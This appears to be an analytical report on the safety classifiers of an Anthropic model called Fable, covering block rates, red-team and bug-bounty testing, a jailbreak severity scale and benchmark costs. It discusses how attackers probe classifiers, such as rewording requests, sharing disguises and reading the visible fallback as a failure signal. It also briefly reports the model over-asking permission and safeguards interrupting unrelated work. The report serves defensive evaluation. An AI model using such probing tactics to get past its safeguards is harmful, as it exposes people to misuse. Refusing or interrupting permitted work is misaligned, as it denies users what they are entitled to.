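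Blocks can also fall because the traffic changes, for instance if security professionals move from Fable to Mythos. Fable's protection stays the same, but an attacker who got through the checks for Mythos would face looser safeguards and would no longer add to Fable's block count. As customers move, the overall risk depends more on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

The four ways of reducing blocks affect the formula and the protection differently.

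| Cause of the fall | Change in the formula | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate classifier | Lower false-positive rate, with detection the same or higher | None or better, if the gain extends to disguised requests |
| Higher threshold | Both rates fall | Weaker, especially against disguised requests |
| Narrower rules | Smaller *p* | Weaker for the newly permitted work |
| Different traffic | Different *N*, *p* or mix of requests | None on Fable itself |

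A developer can use several of these at once, and some can offset others. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the safety margin, which adds blocks, but the total number of blocks still fell because of the new permission to search source code and fewer mistakes.

### Attackers look for the weakest point

Even an accurate detection rate wouldn't be enough to judge how strong the protection is, because it is an average over the requests people happen to send. An attacker can choose what to send and try again after a failure.

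If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. At 98%, it takes only 35, so a drop of one percentage point, which looks negligible in a table of results, roughly halves the number of attempts needed.

Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same words again usually produces a similar score, so attackers change the wording, the language or the claimed purpose and keep whatever seems to help. Fable's visible fallback helps them, because a switch to Opus shows that an attempt failed.

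An average can also hide a method of attack that always works. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prohibited requests in a test use the same disguise. One classifier detects 99% of the requests but misses all 10 disguised ones. Another detects 95% of both the disguised and the undisguised requests. An attacker who discovers the disguise will get past the first classifier every time, despite its higher overall rate, and past the second in about one attempt in 20.

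Attackers can also share what they find. In the original example, with 100 prohibited requests in a million, half of the people sending them might learn the disguise from an online forum. The detection rate would fall to about 50%, but the drop in correct blocks would again be hard to notice among thousands of mistaken ones.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how hard it was to find one method that worked on many questions. They gave attackers eight questions about weapons and counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Against the older pair of classifiers, attackers found four methods that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. Five results are too few for a precise comparison,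 but the hours skilled attackers need are a much better guide to protection than the percentage of requests blocked.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on how much it unlocks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior and ranks between minor and universal. If a developer shrinks the margin, a disguise that used to be minor may unlock something dangerous, even if the attacker is no more skilled and the classifier still blocks every plainly worded request.

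Anthropic doesn't expect to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it uses several layers of protection, including training the model to decline dangerous requests and analyzing patterns of misuse afterwards. Fable may still refuse a request that gets past the classifiers, and an account that makes 60 failed attempts before succeeding should be easier to spot than one that succeeds immediately. Anthropic could therefore weaken the classifiers and strengthen another layer without making the whole system easier to misuse, and its statement that the safeguards are equally robust would still be true.

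### Did Anthropic give something up?

One could reasonably suspect that Fable 5.2's safeguards are weaker, because customers had complained about blocks and raising a classifier's threshold is easier than building a better classifier. If the classifier, rules and traffic stay the same, raising the threshold to block fewer requests never increases detection of harmful ones and usually reduces it.

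However, lost detection can't explain a 55% fall if prohibited requests are as rare as in the original example. If the classifier in that example stopped detecting them altogether, the total would fall by only 99 blocks, or 1%. Nearly all of the eliminated blocks must therefore have been mistakes, whether or not protection weakened. The sceptic would have to argue that removing those mistakes also reduced detection, and the block count isn't evidence for or against that.

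Anthropic also had time between September and November to do more than raise a threshold, since its summer overhaul of the biology classifier took only several weeks.

The best reply to the sceptic is that better classifiers have improved both measures before. In research by Cunningham and colleagues, the final design refused fewer ordinary requests than the older pair of classifiers, and attackers found vulnerabilities in it at about a quarter of the rate. In the formula, the false-positive rate fell, and the attack results suggest that detection of disguised requests rose. Both can happen together when the ROC curve is higher.

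Before attackers tried the older pair and the exchange classifier, the researchers set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. This meant neither could appear more robust just by blocking more. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the researchers did not think this affected the result much.

The precedent is less helpful for Fable's cybersecurity rules. The researchers' classifiers screened for requests for help with weapons, which are usually very different from what ordinary users ask about, while some of the work that Fable's classifiers block looks like everyday programming. The researchers also warn that attackers typically find new ways around defenses that used to work, so a classifier's past success may not last.

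Past improvements show that blocks can fall without weakening protection, but they don't establish that Fable 5.2 improved in the same way. Anthropic could test whether its classifiers are better by setting both versions to the same false-positive rate and having people attack them. To find out whether customers have the same protection as before, it would have to test both versions at the thresholds it uses in practice, because a better classifier with a higher threshold can still be easier to get past.

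## How was the strength of the safeguards tested?

Anthropic reported a different kind of result for each version of Fable, and each would take different evidence to disprove. After thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of prohibited tasks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For Fable 5.2, it said the safeguards were as robust as before.

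| Version | What Anthropic reported | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak found | One technique that works on a wide range of prohibited tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | One jailbreak that belongs in the most serious category |
| Fable 5.2 | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's | Attackers getting through more often, sooner or with worse results than on Fable 5.1 |

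Only the statement about Fable 5.2 compares two versions. It is also the hardest to support, because two sets of safeguards can both pass a test and still differ a lot in strength.

### Thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic's staff attacked the classifiers first. SecurityWeek reports that outsiders then looked for ways past the safeguards in a bug bounty. They spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. According to The Hacker News, a universal jailbreak could have been either a prompt or a harness (software built around the model) that removed the safeguards wholesale.

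The bounty was part of a larger testing effort. Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. It concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model.

Outside teams found no universal jailbreak on long tasks in which Fable works as an agent. The main warning sign was that AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

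AISI's progress could mean a technique that worked on some prohibited tasks but not most, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement. But AISI made that progress quickly, which suggests that attackers' skill matters at least as much as the hours they spend. The universal jailbreaks that experts found outside Cunningham and colleagues' bounty also suggest this.

These tests also came before Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August. The classifier they tested blocked nearly everything about biology, which left attackers few harmless topics they could use to disguise a harmful request. The revised classifier has to allow questions about symptoms and lab results, so the earlier tests are weaker evidence about the biology safeguards on later versions.

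### What an unsuccessful search can establish

Finding nothing in 1,000 hours limits how easy a universal jailbreak can be to find. Suppose people as skilled as the bounty hunters discover one every *T* hours on average, at a steady rate. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is then:

e^(−1,000/*T*)

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of finding none in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
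| 100 hours | 0.005% |
| 333 hours | 5% |
| 1,000 hours | 37% |
| 5,000 hours | 82% |

The bounty therefore practically rules out safeguards that such people could break in 100 hours, but not ones that would take them 1,000 hours, which ten attackers working full time could put in over two and a half weeks. If all the testers together spent 3,000 hours and were equally skilled, the 5% line would rise from 333 hours to 1,000.

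Real attackers don't work at a steady rate, though, and they can share what they find.

Anthropic doesn't claim that Fable has no jailbreaks. In June it expected people to find many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones. It compared jailbreaks to the flaws that all ordinary software has, but noted that those are generally easier to find and repair.

### Public claims that Fable 5 was broken

Within days of Fable 5's launch, a security researcher claimed to have broken through its safety controls by manipulating prompts. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim, arguing that the technique had not bypassed the safety classifiers.

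This reply is stronger for some kinds of jailbreak than for others. If someone talks Fable into writing an insulting poem, they have got past the model's training, but the cybersecurity and biology classifiers were never meant to stop them. Anthropic also excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, because the company publishes those instructions itself. The reply is weaker when the answer would help someone attack a hospital's computers, because then it hardly matters whether the classifiers were bypassed or didn't trigger.

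By the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor, including the Amazon technique that had led to the suspension.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from outside the company, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and independently rechecked every apparent success. Most attacks failed, but the remaining weakness was larger than the averages suggested.

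One reason could be that different attacks work on different requests. Suppose each of the four kinds of attack succeeds on 2% of the requests. The average is then 2% either way, but an attacker can get help with about 157 requests if the attacks all succeed on the same ones, and about 626, or 8%, if each succeeds on different ones.

Because the study tested ten categories of harm, it probably included many requests that Fable's classifiers don't cover. Any of those that succeeded would be failures of the model's training, so the overall result isn't a failure rate for the classifiers.

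Researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested both the original safeguards and the stricter ones that Anthropic trained in June. Anthropic reported that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

CAISI's opinion carries some weight because CAISI is part of the same government that had just imposed export controls on the model. But the public knows that opinion only through Anthropic's account, which doesn't give the hours spent testing, the methods or a success rate. Without those details, readers can't use the phrase "extraordinarily strong" to judge whether a later version is better or worse.

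### A scale for jailbreaks

The argument over Fable 5 was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be to warrant action. Security engineers have a shared scoring system for software flaws, but AI companies and governments had no equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its program for giving trusted organizations access to Mythos for defensive work.

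The draft, which Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
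| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

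Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if Anthropic had no quick way to stop the technique.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that led a model to the same flaw today would score zero, because every scanner detects it.

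By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Yet it led to Fable being unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. A shared scale might have led to a calmer response, or at least a clearer argument about what the technique added.

The scale still depends on someone's judgment of what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, and a company scoring its own product has a reason to decide that they could do a lot. The scale would be more convincing if an outside body did the scoring. It also covers only cybersecurity, so a low score is no reassurance about biology.

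### Fable 5.1 and the fallback model

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means the same as on the draft scale, that statement does not rule out jailbreaks of high, medium or low severity.

This standard also differs from the one Anthropic used for Fable 5. A universal jailbreak that took months to find and great skill to use might rate below critical, while a narrow one could rate as critical if it gave an attacker something devastating. So comparing the results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can't show whether the safeguards became stronger between June and September.

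At that point, Anthropic was still working to make the classifiers more robust. In the meantime, it relied on the wider safety margin, which helps against weak disguises but much less against strong ones.

The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, according to the same system card, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

If an attacker asks Fable for an exploit, the classifiers block the request, and Opus 4.8 writes something usable instead, the attacker gets only what they could have got by asking Opus directly. The classifiers would still have served their purpose, which is to prevent attackers from using Fable's greater ability.

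It would be worse news if the tests included prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file to make an AI agent act against its own user, for example by sending the user's private documents to a stranger. The user is the victim of such an attack, so a mistaken block that switches them to a model more likely to follow the hidden instructions would reduce their security as well as the quality of the responses they get.

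The fallback model also takes over ordinary work. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test in which models work by typing commands, because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Counting successes on Fable and the fallback model together can also make comparisons between versions misleading. Suppose testers make 1,000 attacks on Fable 5.1. The classifiers send 600 to Opus, where 5% succeed, and the other 400 fail against Fable. That makes 30 successes. If Fable 5.2's classifiers send only 300 to Opus, where 5% still succeed, and the rest fail against Fable, there are 15. The success rate has halved, although neither Opus nor the classifiers have become harder to attack. Anthropic can avoid this confusion by counting successes on each model separately.

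### What "as robust" could mean for Fable 5.2

Pogorelec reports Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but doesn't describe the tests behind it. A direct comparison would belong in the system card, which has chapters on cybersecurity and safeguards. Mowshowitz also lists testing by AISI in the card's alignment chapter, so that testing probably concerned the model's own conduct rather than how well the classifiers resist attack.

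Government testers may also have attacked the safeguards. In June, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to any new model that materially advanced the frontier in an area relevant to national security, along with its safeguards. The partners could then run their own tests before the release. This promise covered Fable 5.2 only if Anthropic considered the model a large enough advance.

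The claim that the safeguards are equally strong could rest on a matched test, in which equally skilled people attack both versions for the same time and with the same goals. It could also rest on testers having found no critical jailbreak in either version, which would be much weaker evidence. Suppose attackers need 10,000 hours on average to find a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 and only 1,000 hours in Fable 5.2. If testers spend 1,000 hours on each, they have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing in either, even though Fable 5.2 is ten times easier to break.

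Anthropic's main result for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was that nobody had found a sufficiently serious jailbreak. If the claim for Fable 5.2 has the same basis, "no sign of being weaker" would be more accurate than "as robust".

A matched test works better if the testers also count smaller successes, such as narrow jailbreaks, because universal jailbreaks are too rare to compare. If they found one narrow jailbreak per 100 hours on Fable 5.1 and two per 100 hours on Fable 5.2, they would need about 2,300 hours on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

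If testers found 20 jailbreaks in each version in the same number of hours, Fable 5.2 could still be anywhere from about half to almost twice as easy to break as the other version (95% confidence interval). A claim of equal robustness therefore needs a margin of error, as does the 55% figure.

A fair test of the safeguards needs attackers who can adapt after each failure. Replaying a library of old attacks against both versions would be easy and make the comparison exact, but it would unfairly favor the newer version because Anthropic trains new classifiers on attacks it already knows.

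### Equal robustness and unequal risk

Suppose a matched test did show that both versions were equally hard to break. The risk could still have risen, because it also depends on how often people attack and how much damage each success allows:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If a jailbroken Fable 5.2 could do twice as much damage as a jailbroken Fable 5.1, attackers would have to succeed half as often for the expected harm to stay the same. Doubling is a reasonable example because Mozilla found about twice as many vulnerabilities with Mythos 5.2, though finding flaws is only one step in an attack. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper and faster, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

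The evidence on biology is more mixed. In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, another Claude model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The comparison is with an Opus model, so it doesn't measure how much more dangerous Fable became between September and November.

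If freely available models have improved as much as Fable has, jailbreaking Fable gains an attacker no more than it did before. That possibility makes a large rise in risk less certain, and Anthropic applies the same logic in its scale when it scores Log4Shell at zero today. But Anthropic also says Fable leads in the kinds of technical work where a jailbreak would be most valuable.

The reasoning that led Anthropic to widen Fable 5.1's safety margin implies that Fable 5.2 is somewhat riskier than Fable 5.1 if its safeguards are only as robust and the other layers of protection have not improved.

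### Why Anthropic accepted the remaining risk

SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting adversaries, including people who could profit from cyberattacks, to be motivated to get around Fable's safety measures.

Less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model like this and had limited it to a handful of organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It then judged them "robust enough for a general release", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

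Anthropic argues, in part, that a jailbreak doesn't have to be impossible if it takes enough time and effort. An attacker who takes months to get past the classifiers still faces the other layers of protection. Meanwhile, everyone else can use a model that would otherwise have been limited to a few organizations.

Anthropic also expects to fix weaknesses as people find them. It opened a program on HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security problems, and planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

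These reasons apply most to ordinary criminals, who will often choose an easier tool if Fable takes too much effort. They apply less to a government weapons program that can spend months on specialist work and has no reason to report what it finds. A jailbreak that such a program found and kept to itself would score low for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, even though the people most likely to do harm with it would already have it. Anthropic can retrain a classifier after it learns of a jailbreak, but anyone who has already copied the instructions will still have them.

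## What have users and outside testers found since release?

Users and outside testers have added little evidence on whether the classifiers block fewer requests on Fable 5.2. Tests and reviews from its first week mostly cover the model's capabilities. The gap between Fable's and Mythos's benchmark scores indirectly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance, but it can't confirm the 55% drop in blocked requests.

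### Outside tests

Artificial Analysis, which recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its Fable 5 tasks in June, has also tested Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model led the company's index with a score of 65 and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. These figures don't show how often Fable 5.2 fell back to Opus.

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, gave Fable 5.2 real-world programming tasks in Claude Code and checked whether the resulting code worked and whether it was secure. The model scored 64.8% for working code and 36.9% for security, the same security score as Fable 5.1 (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*).

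If blocks had caused many of Fable 5.1's attempts to fail, halving them should have raised the security score. Perhaps the classifiers rarely interrupted these tasks, or something else cancelled out the gain. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training. Removing them could have hidden a small improvement.

The median task took 1.9 minutes, down from 7.2 with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's output is 30% faster, but that explains only a small part of the drop, so the model probably also finished the tasks in less text or fewer steps. With fewer steps, the classifiers have fewer chances to interrupt, so a programmer might see fewer blocks per task even if the classifiers were just as likely to block each step.

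The anonymous exam test from June would be easy to repeat, since it used only 120 short questions. A tester would need to run it on both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, because the August biology update alone should have removed many of the blocks recorded in June. Data retention is also an obstacle for companies with private test questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators withheld their questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days, which is still the default for Fable 5.2.

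### Early reviews

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had early access to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. In June, he wrote in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) that he had tested the earlier model on everything except software security, which the safeguards essentially ruled out. In November, he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the new model was "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

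Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to hack some hardware, which sounds like security work. But people also use "hack" for modifying a gadget they own, which the classifiers may never have been meant to stop. One request also can't show how often blocks occur. A penetration tester or virologist who used Fable every day could give much better evidence than a reviewer trying a bit of everything.

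Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who also had early access, complained of a "hall monitor". He more likely meant a model that keeps stopping to ask permission than a separate classifier that steps in. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers approvals, "caution that builds up" and refusals, and applies to both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos has looser safeguards, so behavior the two share probably comes from the model itself.

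The guide's mention of refusals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic's API also calls blocks refusals. If an agent asks for approval before deleting each file in a folder, the user can try to fix that with clearer instructions. The 55% figure doesn't count such interruptions, so Shumer's complaint is probably not evidence against it.

Mowshowitz's assessment of the biology risk is more favorable to Anthropic. In his commentary on the system card, he agreed with the company that the model's modest improvement was unlikely to have taken it past Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk. His assessment concerns how dangerous the model is, not how precise the classifiers are.

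Mowshowitz was less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. He wanted the company to explain what result would have crossed the threshold, and he doubted that its method would warn it before a later model crossed it. If Anthropic's tests miss a jump in ability, safeguards that were adequate for one version may be too weak for the next.

### What the safeguards cost in benchmark scores

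Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a difference between their scores should come from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic has published scores for both for all three versions since June.

| Version | Benchmark | Fable | Mythos | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 80.3% | 0.3 |
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | 95.5% | 0.5 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 3.7 |
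| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 |

A small gap may just mean that a benchmark contains little work that the classifiers mistake for an attack. In the first two rows, Fable 5 had gaps of half a point or less on two software engineering tests in June, when its classifiers were blocking almost all of biology. The difference between the last two rows is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards now hinder the model much less.

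Anthropic attributed the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to tasks interrupted by "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". Yet paddo describes the benchmark as 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making programs run faster on graphics chips, none of which is cybersecurity. Anthropic's wording suggests it ran the test before it had finished improving the classifiers for Fable 5.1. If so, the gap overstates how much the safeguards hurt Fable 5.1's performance for users, and is a poor baseline for judging Fable 5.2.

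paddo considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of only about two points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 10.6 points, so chance alone could just about explain it. Anthropic's statement that the safeguards interrupted some of the tasks is better evidence than the scores.

The gap for Fable 5.2 is even less certain. If its scores have similar errors, the safeguards could have lowered its Terminal-Bench-Science score by as much as 6 points, or not at all. The apparent improvement, from a gap of 5.1 points to one of 0.7, would have an interval of about −3 to 12 points, even if the two benchmarks were equally likely to trigger the classifiers.

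The gap also depends on what happens after a block:

score gap = share of tasks blocked × average loss on a blocked task

Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the system card, reports that in June 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. The fallbacks lowered the overall score by 3.7 points, an average of about 18 points per affected attempt. If blocked attempts had scored zero instead, blocking about 4% of all attempts would have lowered the score by the same amount.

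The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Fable 5.2. If each fallback still lowers a task's score by 18 points, a gap of 0.7 points means the classifiers interrupted about 4% of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. At the upper end of the margin of error, they could have interrupted about a third, so the score gap is a very imprecise measure of how often requests are blocked.

A fairer comparison would use one benchmark for all four models, but no benchmark in Anthropic's comparison table has scores for all of them. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science but gives no score there for Mythos 5.1. If it published that score, readers could compare the gap within each pair on the same tasks. The number of interrupted tasks would be a better measure still, because it would not depend on how well Opus did afterwards.

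Fewer blocks could also raise Fable's scores from one version to the next. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable rose from 31.4% in version 5.1 to 51.4% in version 5.2. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, as quoted by paddo, tasks interrupted by the safeguards scored zero on this benchmark, so fewer interruptions could explain some of the increase, though they are unlikely to explain most of it. If blocks had stopped a tenth of Fable 5.1's tasks, removing them all would have added only about 3.5 points.

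### What a blocked user can do

Fable 5.2's classifiers still block exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research. On earlier versions, Anthropic's restrictions on AI development also covered writing kernels (the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations) for certain non-standard chips. These blocks are intentional, so a more accurate classifier won't remove them.

Organizations can apply to the verification programs instead. The cybersecurity program now covers Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Mythos 5.2 is the strongest of these, but an applicant who gets access only to Opus 5.5 may not lose much. Anthropic published these scores for the models without Fable's safeguards.

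| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, on cybersecurity | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1, the strongest model Anthropic offered in September, on all three tests. Verified users still have some safeguards, though looser ones, so they may not get quite these results.

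Defenders may still have trouble using Fable after they pass vetting and join a program. In September, paddo found a comment from someone who said they were in the cybersecurity program and still found Fable unusable for detection engineering, which means writing the rules that spot an intrusion. Another commenter said the program lifted safeguards for whole organizations, not individual users. Both comments are anonymous and concern the previous version.

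People outside the programs can try choosing Opus 5.5 themselves, since it is newer than the Opus models that take over after a block. Anthropic recommends it for most everyday coding and office work, and Mowshowitz considers Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. So a programmer whose ordinary debugging keeps triggering blocks may lose little by starting with Opus 5.5, although it has safeguards of its own. The loss is larger in demanding scientific work, as Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, about 16 points below Fable 5.2.

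### Changes since the release

Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated checks on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so a business can have safety monitoring without letting Anthropic keep its conversations. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention. The safeguards could let more businesses with confidential work use Fable, but they don't change what the classifiers block.

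Mowshowitz also links to what is reportedly Fable 5.2's system prompt, posted by Pliny, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaking AI models. The text is about 950,000 characters long. Even if it is genuine, it doesn't show that anyone got Fable 5.2 to write an exploit or help with a biological weapon.
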